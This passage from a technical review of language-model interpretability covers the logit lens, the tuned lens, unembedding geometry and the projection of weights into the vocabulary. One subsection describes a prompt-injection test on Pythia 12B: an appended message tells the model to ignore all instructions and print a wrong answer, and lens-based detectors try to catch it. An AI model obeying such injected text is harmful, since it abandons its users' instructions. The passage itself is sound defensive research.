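The gain rescales each axis, which can change the order of the word list. With a gain of (0.5, 2), for example, B moves above A. A researcher who applies $W_U$ to a direction without the gain is therefore using the wrong coordinates.

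The offset term, $\beta W_U$, does not depend on the state, so it adds the same amount to a given token's score on every prompt. With $\beta$ = (0, 2), A gains nothing, B gains 2 and C gains 4, so even a vector of zeros produces the list C, B, A. Of the eight models Macocco and colleagues examined, Pythia 12B, OPT-13B and StableLM 2 12B have such an offset, and the other five use RMSNorm, which has none. A researcher who projects a neuron's weights or a learned direction should include the gain but leave out the offset, because the norm adds the offset once to the whole state, not once for each part.

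Published logit lenses differ in how much of the norm they apply. *interpreting GPT* plots activations taken after the division but before the gain and offset, while the formula in Belrose and colleagues applies the complete norm. Two results labeled "logit lens" may therefore come from slightly different calculations.

### What the strongest directions of the matrix favour

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix shows which directions in the residual stream affect the scores most. It finds perpendicular directions, each with a pattern of score changes over the vocabulary and a singular value that measures how large those changes are. In the example, a step of length 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) produces a vector of score changes with length 3, and a step of the same length along (1, −1) produces one with length 1, so the singular values are 3 and 1. The first direction raises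 the scores of all three tokens, C's most of all, while the second separates A's score from B's.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied this to the output matrices of three models and listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. The table also counts tokens with unusually weak vectors.

| Model | Largest singular value ÷ second largest | Tokens on one of the most coherent directions | Tokens with weak vectors |
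|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.90 | punctuation, "and", "the", "to" | 9,819 (4.9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.82 | English words printed with the old long s | 5,543 (2.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.92 | Korean characters | 5,885 (3.9%) |

Other directions in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, group software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". The matrix therefore contains readable clusters before anyone projects a state. For a random vector with equal variance in every direction, each direction's contribution to the variance of the scores is proportional to its squared singular value. The strongest direction then contributes almost 15 times as much as the second strongest in Gemma, and about 35 times as much in Qwen. Some of a list's apparent coherence may therefore come from the matrix.

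Miyashita also interprets the ratios as signs of how developers chose their training data. This goes further than the evidence, because Miyashita neither centres the matrices nor folds in the gain. Shifting the three token vectors by (−1, −1) lowers the ratio in the example from 3 to 1.73 without changing any prediction. The sign of a singular direction is also arbitrary, so listing only the top tokens shows one end of the direction and leaves out the other.

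The strongest direction often reflects how common tokens are. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found this in Llama 2, where one singular value is much larger than the rest. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M that raise or lower each token's score according to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Its vocabulary projection would tend to be a list of unrelated rare words, although the neuron makes the model's predictions less confident.

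In some models, the residual stream also contains a nearly constant component that raises the scores of common tokens. Macocco and colleagues ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through eight models and looked for outlier dimensions, meaning entries of the last-layer vector that are extreme on at least half of the passages. In Pythia 12B, 36 of the 5,120 dimensions are outliers. When only those 36 were kept, the model predicted "the" on 15,272 passages and used 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally. Setting the 36 to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference.

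The bonus does not depend on context. Even when Pythia correctly predicted "States", the outlier dimensions raised "the" by about as much as when it predicted "the", and the remaining dimensions had to outweigh that increase. Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B the outlier dimensions' contributions roughly cancelled out, and in StableLM they favoured no clear set of tokens.

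Most of these dimensions become extreme only near the end of the network, so a middle-layer state lacks part of the bonus that later layers add. This could be one source of the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens, though nobody seems to have tested this. A preference for common tokens could also favour English in a multilingual model.

### Undertrained tokens

The weak vectors in the table belong mostly to tokens that entered the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in training. Miyashita scores each token by summing the absolute values of its coordinates along all the singular directions, and flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average. In GPT-OSS-120B, reserved entries that decode to nothing scored lowest, and a cluster of Chinese gambling spam and a token already known to make models behave erratically scored slightly higher. In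 Gemma, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly control characters and single letters. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and Miyashita did not check it against labelled sets of faulty tokens.

Undertrained tokens affect cosine lists far more than score lists. Add a fourth token to the example, D = (0.03, 0.01). Its score is 0.1, which puts it last in the score list. But it points in exactly the same direction as $h$, so its cosine is 1 and it comes first in the cosine list. The direction of an undertrained token is nearly accidental, and the vocabulary contains thousands of them, so some will happen to point in a similar direction to almost any state.

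### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Other directions have very small singular values. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop almost to zero at about the 755th. Changing an activation along the last dozen or so directions therefore has almost no direct effect on any token's score.

A component that has zero dot product with every token can still affect the output through the norm. Suppose every vector in the example has a third coordinate, which is 0 for all tokens. With RMSNorm, the state (3, 1, 0) gives C a probability of 92%. The state (3, 1, 6) has the same dot products with the tokens, but RMSNorm divides it by a larger number because it is longer, and the probability of C falls to 69%. The order stays C, A, B. A neuron that writes only along the third axis therefore changes the model's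 confidence even though its score is zero for every token.

Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 with large weights but little direct effect on the scores, and named them entropy neurons. To show that these neurons act through the norm, Stolfo and colleagues reset individual neurons to their average activation, once letting the norm change and once holding its divisor fixed. For ordinary neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. For the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, around 80% of the effect disappeared when the divisor was fixed, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 made the model less certain when it was repeating earlier text, and limiting that neuron to its usual activation reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

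Cancedda studied the weakest 5% of directions in Llama 2 and called them "dark" because the logit lens is likely to miss them. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the feed-forward network at layer 3 writes a very large vector at the first token position, almost entirely along dark directions. Attention heads rely on this vector because each head must distribute a fixed total of attention even when no earlier token is relevant. With the vector there, a head can put the excess on the first token, where it does little harm.

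Removing the dark part of the residual stream after an early layer damaged the model more than removing equally many random directions, and its text broke down into repeated fragments. When Cancedda instead kept the dark directions and removed a different 25% after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Swapping the dark parts between prompts at every position except the first did not cause the same damage, which indicates that the model mainly uses them at the first token. A word list for that position would reveal almost nothing about why the model needs it.

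### Rogue dimensions

A few entries of the residual stream can be so large that they dominate the cosine similarity between states. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them rogue dimensions and measured how much each entry contributes to the cosine between two random tokens' states. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single entry out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. When they removed the three largest contributors in the last layer of GPT-2 and recalculated the cosines, the new values explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones.

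Timkey and van Schijndel then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. Dimensions that dominated the cosines did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions. This is compatible with the drop in Pythia's accuracy without its outlier dimensions, since those dimensions matter to the output but account for only part of it.

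A large and nearly constant entry in the state adds a nearly fixed offset to each word's score. Suppose every state in the example has a third coordinate of 20, and the third coordinates of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. The scores for $h$ become 5, 7 and 6, and B leads although nothing specific to this prompt favours it. Belrose and colleagues note that rogue dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, so they may distort a lens's output at some depths and not at others.

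### Controls

**Folding in the gain and centring the matrix.** Multiplying $W_U$ by the gain beforehand, as Stolfo and colleagues and Cancedda do, leaves the model's output unchanged and puts weights and learned directions in the right coordinates. Stolfo and colleagues also subtract the average token vector from every token vector. In the example this average is (1, 1), so centring is the shift in the earlier table. Centring makes cosines comparable between studies, but this way of centring is a convention. An average weighted by token frequency would be just as defensible and would give different cosines.

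A researcher can **subtract a baseline readout** by projecting the average state at the same layer and subtracting its scores from the original ones. If the average in the example is (2, 2), its scores are 2, 2 and 8. Subtracting them from 3, 1 and 8 leaves 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. A now ranks first because it most distinguishes this state from a typical one. The subtraction cancels the offset and any constant rogue dimension. However, the new list no longer shows what the model would predict, and it hides any concept present in all the prompts used to compute the average.

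Timkey and van Schijndel also divide each dimension by its standard deviation, after which cosines between states agree better with human judgments of word similarity. This works for comparing states with each other, but using it to read words would rescale the state without adjusting the token vectors to match.

**Comparison with random directions.** If the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-2 Small pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.15, so a cosine of that size between a direction and its top token may not be meaningful. Real token vectors cluster, so the baseline should come from projecting random vectors through the model's actual unembedding matrix. Random vectors with the same variance in each direction as the model's own activations make a stricter comparison, because they include the rogue dimensions.

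It is useful to report ranks as well as cosines, because a token's rank by score stays the same when all the token vectors are shifted equally, or when the coordinates of the state and the matrix are changed together, while its cosine may change. Rank doesn't show margins, so a token in first place may lead by 5 or by 0.01, and it still reflects the length of the token's vector and the token's frequency. If a token ranks high by score, stays high after the baseline is removed and outscores the random vectors, the state probably accounts for some of its rank. None of these controls can correct for a change of coordinates between layers, which requires a separate map for each layer.

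## The tuned lens: a trained correction and what it adds

The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer and applies it before the final norm and the unembedding. It predicts a model's output much better than the logit lens does, but results from 2026 suggest that its word lists may not describe the contents of early layers any better.

### From a missing update to a learned map

The logit lens takes the state $h_\ell$ and leaves out the updates of all the remaining layers, even if these are far from zero on average. Belrose and colleagues point out that the model may rely on this average as a fixed offset. Their first change is to replace the missing sum with a constant vector $b_\ell$, whose value training determines:

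$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant is the same for every prompt and every position. It can correct a shift between layers, but the documentation of the software library, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, lists rotations and stretches as well. Correcting those takes a matrix $A_\ell$, which gives the full formula:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

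If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, this is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. The model's own norm and unembedding are not trained, which leaves fewer values to train. In Pythia 12B, each layer's translator has about 26 million values, while a new unembedding for that layer would have about ten times as many. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding for each layer also took longer and often gave worse predictions.

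Training adjusts each translator to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Each translator starts as the identity map and trains for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens of text. In 2023, a machine with eight GPUs could train the translators for all layers of a model in under an hour.

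The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, not the word that actually comes next. With true labels, a lens could lower its loss by computing something that the model has not. If a model wrongly predicted that spiders have six legs, training on true labels would still push the lens towards "8". Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, trained both kinds of lens. They gave six open models long sequences of letters from small random processes, whose true next-letter probabilities they could calculate. For most combinations of model and process, the lens trained on these probabilities came closer to them than the model's own output did. Such a lens shows that the activations contain useful information, but Balcells and colleagues warn that its map may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't use.

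Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, training doesn't reward it for outperforming the model. But training still rewards it for using any information in a layer's activations that helps predict that output, even at layers where the model has not yet computed the answer.

### Prediction, drift and transfer

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia families and on GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity was consistently lower than the logit lens's and varied less between separately trained models. The GPT-Neo results, including the much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, come from a version that keeps the model's last layer, so they isolate the translator's effect less clearly than the other results do.

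*Darkness Visible* (2026) measured the gain more recently, on a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens. After the first layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the seventh layer, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%. The gap then narrowed, and after the last layer both lenses reached 39.0%.

To test whether layers use different coordinates, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the states, which record how the vector's entries vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from the earlier ones.

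They then applied each layer's translator to other layers. Neighbouring layers could usually share a translator with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger for pairs of layers with less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). We would expect this if translators correct for drifting coordinates, but layers that are far apart probably differ in other ways too, so the correlation does not show that drift is the cause. The loss was also larger when a translator was moved from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them than when one was moved the other way.

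Translators trained on one model can also work on a related model. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA 13B's translators with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher with LLaMA's translators, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have barely changed the coordinates that the lens reads, at least in this pair of models.

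### Causal tests of the lens's directions

A trained map could predict well by using features that happen to accompany the answer but play no part in producing it. Belrose and colleagues designed two tests for this. The first, causal basis extraction, finds the directions that matter most to the lens and checks whether they also matter to the model. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is the average change in the function's output when one erases $v$ from the state:

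$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the dataset, because setting the component to zero could push the state outside its normal range and exaggerate the effect. An optimizer searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on until it has a full set. The researchers then erase the same directions during a normal run of the model and measure how much its final output changes.

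At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between influence on the lens and influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. But erasing even the directions that the lens hardly used changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the later layers use more of the state than the lens does. The correlation might be high just because states vary more along some directions than others, and erasing a high-variance direction could disturb almost any function of the state. A comparison with directions chosen by variance alone would help rule this out.

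Influence measures only the size of a change. The other test, stimulus-response alignment, asks whether the lens and the model change in the same way. If an intervention doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens's output, it should also raise "dog" in the model's. The intervention takes the subspace spanned by the lens's ten most influential directions and replaces that part of the state with the corresponding part from a random other text. For each token $t$, let $s_t$ be the resulting change in log probability under the lens and $r_t$ the change under the model, each measured relative to its weighted average over the vocabulary. The alignment is

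$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, s_t\, r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t\, s_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_t\, r_t^2}}$$

where the weight $w_t$ is the model's original probability for the token, so that thousands of rare tokens do not dominate the result. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads from directions that the model uses. They are much weaker evidence about the words the lens displays. Causal basis extraction finds directions but doesn't name them, and alignment is an average over the vocabulary that could be high even if the top word were wrong. Both tests also measure changes in the lens's output. The constant $b_\ell$ is the same before and after each change, so it mostly cancels out, though not entirely because of the norm. Neither test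 can therefore show whether a word is on the list because of the state or because of the constant.

Belrose and colleagues did run one check on the lists themselves. They projected vectors from the attention weights of a small Pythia model into lists of tokens and scored each list by how similar its tokens were in meaning, then did the same with randomly shuffled weights. For one set of vectors, the real weights scored 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens, while the shuffled weights scored 0.070 and 0.116. Shuffled weights thus scored as high with the tuned lens as real weights did with the logit lens. The tuned lens widened the gap between real and shuffled weights only from 0.047 to 0.051, and in preliminary experiments with larger models, the researchers found much less improvement.

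### Detecting prompt injections

The tuned lens also records how the model's prediction develops over the layers, and Belrose and colleagues tried to use this record to detect prompt injections, in which text from an untrusted source tells the model to disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of test questions, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer they recorded the lens's log probability for every answer option, then fitted standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only.

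The simpler baseline measures how far the middle-layer state lies from the states on normal prompts, without converting anything into words. It uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the usual spread of the states in each direction. The table gives the chance that the detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both lens columns use the same detector, the local outlier factor.

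| Questions | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens usually detected the attack better than the logit lens, but it beat the distance measure on only one set of questions and lost to it on two. Detection was easiest where the attack worked best, as on BoolQ, where the injected message cut the model's accuracy from 67% to zero. The attack clearly changes the activations, and detecting that change mostly didn't require translating them into predictions. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the distance measure uses the whole state at one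 layer while the lens follows a few numbers through all the layers.

The tuned lens had a clearer advantage in estimating how difficult a question is. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. The two were positively correlated on all 11 sets of questions they reported, and the correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them.

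### What the constant contributes

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined what a tuned lens had learned on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's and logit lens's directions for a token had an average cosine of about 0.9, yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the top token. The tuned lens's directions depend only on its matrix, so the researchers tried removing its constant. The KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts then fell to nearly zero.

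In these layers, the trained matrix was close to the identity, so the tuned lens was approximately the logit lens plus a constant. Its better predictions came from the constant, which does not depend on the input.

Adding a constant can greatly improve the average prediction. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "the" and "spider". The model's final output gives "the" a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, while an early-layer logit lens gives it 0.1 on both. The average KL divergence is 1.38 bits. Adding a constant that raises "the" to 0.6 on both prompts, which is the model's average, reduces the divergence to 0.30 bits, although the lens still gives both prompts the same prediction. The 1.08 bits removed were entirely what Belrose and colleagues call bias.

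Something similar may explain part of the gain in the 12-layer model. Before the first layer, the tuned lens raised accuracy from 0.7% to 3.5%. Always answering "the" would do about as well on the Wikipedia text that Gupta and colleagues used, where it makes up 4 to 5% of tokens. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2023 that the constant in some models' prediction heads has a similar effect, moving the output towards the frequencies of words in the training text. By the seventh layer, however, accuracy is 19%, far more than any fixed guess could reach, so the tuned lens must be using the state there.

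The finding on Claude has limits. The standard recipe starts with the matrix at the identity, and weight decay can keep it close. A matrix near the identity may therefore mean that no useful linear map existed or that training did not find it. Either way, the improvement in this lens's word lists at those layers comes from something other than the prompt. The result also concerns only one model, and Gurnee and colleagues developed the competing Jacobian lens.

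The tuned lens has a different problem in the middle layers, where it can rank the model's upcoming output above the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a two-step question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red". From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens ranked "red" first. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On a prompt that ended a line of a poem, the tuned lens mostly showed whitespace, because whitespace came next.

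The training loss makes this outcome likely. If the lens gives "Mars" a probability of 0.5 and the model's final output gives it almost none, the KL divergence is at least 1 bit, however well the lens distributes the rest. The loss therefore penalises the lens for showing the intermediate accurately. A lens that detects early on that the answer will be a colour, and predicts the most likely one, scores better but shows less of what the layer contains. Barez and colleagues likewise write that the tuned lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

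### Recent studies that rely on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for the tuned lens, using it to argue that early layers predict common words and later layers refine the prediction. The logit lens instead ranks rare tokens highest in the early layers, which the researchers regard as a failure to decode those layers. They also argue that the tuned lens does not itself create the preference for common words.

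They argue that the lens does not overrate common tokens, since its average probability for each token matches the model's final average. But a constant alone can produce this match, as the two-token example shows. They also note that every layer's translator is trained with the same loss, yet common words dominate only in the early layers. That pattern would also arise if the constant mattered most in layers where a linear map can extract little else.

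Their strongest evidence comes from retraining the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its weight in the loss can't be the whole explanation. The constant could still explain the result, because the unembedding often has a direction that raises all common tokens together, and a constant fitted to the other common words might raise "the" along with them. Removing the constant from the Pythia lens would test this more directly. So far, the results support the view that such a lens can extract little information about the next token from early states, but they don't establish that the model itself guesses "the".

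This affects another of their findings. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the list at about layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. The model may well finish easier words sooner, but a lens that ranks "the" first on most prompts will also make the model appear to settle on it early whenever it is the right answer.

Their result on multiple-choice questions is more secure because activation patching, which does not use the lens, also supports it. The two methods agreed in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, where the lens kept ranking "neutral" near the top although the only valid answers were "positive" and "negative".

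The experiments by Balcells and colleagues give the tuned lens better support. Besides the lens trained on true probabilities, they trained an ordinary one only on the models' outputs. In early to middle layers, the ordinary lens's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs were. A constant can't explain this, because the correct prediction changes with the preceding letters. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the later layers move the prediction away from the letter sequence and towards habits learned from ordinary text. Alternatively, the lens may average out some of the errors in the outputs, because it is a simple map fitted to many of them.

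Belrose and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. When the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, the lens's accuracy peaked at 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Someone who read only the final output would not have known that the predictions from earlier layers were more accurate.

In other studies, the choice of lens has made little difference. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 of their true-or-false questions and found no sign of a significant effect on their results, though they call the check exploratory. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the positions that hold pieces of the image in models that take images as input. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in three others. The model's next-token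 prediction may mean little at these positions, and if so, training a lens to match it would not help.

The training text may also matter. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trained translators on Indian languages because earlier applications had concentrated on English. If a translator's constant partly encodes word frequency, a constant fitted to English text could favour English words when the model processes Hindi.

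Some uses of the tuned lens depend only on its matrix. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for attention heads that retrieve an answer without copying it word for word. It scores a head by how much its output $o$ raises the answer token's logit. It computes this as $o A_\ell u$, where $u$ is the token's unembedding vector, while the plain version uses $o\,u$. The constant adds the same amount for every earlier position the head might read from, so it can't affect which position scores highest. But where the matrix is close to the identity, as in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this correction would change almost nothing. A single matrix also can't represent what a later feed-forward network does to the head's output, so a head whose output points to the answer only after that step scores low with or without the tuned lens.

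## Reading feed-forward and attention weights as words

Weights have no output of their own to compare a word list with, so researchers rely on people to judge whether the top tokens share a theme, and on experiments that remove or amplify the weights.

### The vectors a feed-forward layer adds

A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons, each with two weight vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The neuron takes the dot product of the incoming state $h$ with its key, passes the result through an activation function $f$, and multiplies its value vector by the outcome. The layer adds up these products:

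$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i f(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i = \sum_i m_i\,v_i$$

Only the activations $m_i$ depend on the prompt, not the value vectors $v_i$. The smallest GPT-2 has about 37,000 value vectors. Each has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one score per token. If $u_t$ is token $t$'s vector in $W_U$, neuron $i$ changes that token's score by $m_i\,(v_i\cdot u_t)$, ignoring the final norm.

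Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, describe a positive change in a token's score as raising its probability. But the probability depends on how the score changes relative to the scores of competing tokens. A token whose score rises by 1 becomes less likely if the scores of the other leading tokens rise by 3.

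To check whether the lists make sense, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from the smallest GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens for each vector, described any pattern shared by at least four tokens, and classified it as semantic, syntactic or (for WikiLM) names. One GPT-2 list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The students also judged random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and the complete outputs of feed-forward layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that fit a pattern.

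| What the students judged | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole layer outputs, not counting function words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These are shares of tokens, not of vectors. In GPT-2, about 11 of a value vector's 30 tokens fit a pattern on average, compared with about 5 for a random vector. Because four tokens were enough to count as a pattern, the students found roughly one pattern for every two random vectors, so finding a pattern is weak evidence about any individual vector.

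The type of pattern is more informative. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens belonged to a semantic pattern, against 4% for random vectors. In WikiLM, every pattern found in the random vectors' top tokens consisted of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary.

Geva and colleagues think the students missed some real themes, because a pattern such as European villages near rivers is hard to recognise without context. They may be right, but people who look harder will also find more patterns in random lists.

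With function words and punctuation excluded, the complete outputs were less readable than the individual value vectors. Later layers receive the sum of these vectors, not the separate vectors, so a person can understand many of the individual vectors and still be unable to read what the layer has added.

### Turning value vectors on

Geva and colleagues also used the lists to change what GPT-2 writes. They spent under five minutes finding value vectors whose top tokens were coherent sets of positive words, such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed the activations of ten of them at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

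Geva and colleagues chose a second set of ten vectors using an automatic toxicity rating of their top tokens. They turned these on in the same way, but toxicity fell only to 52.7%. This makes it less likely that part of the fall with the hand-picked vectors came simply from disturbing the model. The theme of the hand-picked vectors therefore seems to have mattered, although ten value vectors chosen at random would have been a cleaner comparison.

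In the experiment, forcing these vectors on pushed the text in the direction their words suggest. This does not show when the model activates them on its own, or that it uses them to avoid toxic language.

### Projecting both sides of a matrix

Value vectors only describe what a layer writes to the residual stream. Layers also read from the stream, using keys and attention matrices, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the projection to these weights. It rewrites them to act on a list of word scores instead of on the state itself.

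For a key, this requires a right-inverse of the unembedding matrix, meaning a matrix $R$ for which $W_UR$ is the identity. Inserting the pair changes nothing:

$$h\,k^\top = (h\,W_U)(R\,k^\top)$$

The first factor is the logit lens's scores for $h$ (without the norm). The second has one weight per token, which a person can read as the words that activate the neuron.

An attention head has two matrices of interest. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ turns the state at an earlier position into what the head adds, while the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how strongly one position attends to another. The same insertion gives

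$$h\,W_{VO}W_U = (h\,W_U)\,(R\,W_{VO}W_U)$$

$$h_i\,W_{QK}\,h_j^\top = (h_iW_U)\,(R\,W_{QK}R^\top)\,(h_jW_U)^\top$$

The last matrix in the first equation and the middle matrix in the second each have a row and a column for every token. In the value-output case, the entry for "France" and "Paris" indicates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". For GPT-2, such a matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. But in the medium-sized version, each head passes its information through only 64 numbers, so the matrix has a rank of at most 64 and its entries cannot vary independently. The entry for a striking pair of words may therefore be a by-product of what the head does for other pairs.

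There are infinitely many right-inverses because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has dimensions. In the earlier example, the token vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 2). If a neuron has the key (1, 0) and the state is (3, 1), the neuron's dot product is 3, and the token scores are 3, 1 and 8.

| Matrix used for $R$ | A | B | C | Dot product it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
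| One right-inverse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Another right-inverse | −1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 3 |
| Transpose of $W_U$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

The first three rows reproduce the neuron exactly for every state, but two of them put A first and one puts C first. So the algebra alone can't determine which words the neuron responds to.

In practice, Dar and colleagues use the transpose, although it is not a right-inverse. They found that the largest entries under the pseudoinverse represent the whole vector poorly, which matters because a person reads only the top few dozen. The top entries under the transpose preserve more of the vector, at least in GPT-2 medium and similar models.

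They also interpret the transpose as ranking tokens by how strongly their vectors would activate the neuron, since it takes the dot product of the key with every token's vector. This is sensible to measure, but the neuron rarely receives a token vector alone. In a middle layer, its input is the sum of a token vector and many updates.

Dar and colleagues leave out biases and LayerNorm, arguing that normalisation changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is true of LayerNorm's division step, but its mean subtraction and gain can change the direction. They report that projecting GPT-2's weights without LayerNorm still worked well.

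### Separately trained models and fine-tuning

If a vocabulary projection captures something real about the weights, two models that learned the same task should have similar projections. Dar and colleagues tested this on copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in their random starting weights. They projected the weights of two copies, computed the correlation between every pair of projected vectors, and averaged the absolute values for each pair of layers. They then matched the layers one to one to maximise the total correlation. Layers mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other copy, but without the projection the matching looked random.

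The comparison without projection was bound to fail because nothing makes two models with different starting weights use the same coordinates, while tokens mean the same thing in both. The result shows that the projected weights contain information about depth that the two models share, but not that the top tokens explain what a layer does. The correlations use the whole vocabulary and could partly reflect a general pattern, such as a preference for common words.

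Dar and colleagues ran a harder test by transferring states between models. They translated states from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary into the coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, then passed them to three layers they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing. Translation through the vocabulary therefore preserves some usable information, but not reliably.

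Dar and colleagues also checked the words more directly by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and projecting the difference. The difference or its negative often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", which suit a task about reviews. Such words appeared for the query, key and value matrices of attention and for the feed-forward keys, but not for the feed-forward value vectors or the attention output matrix.

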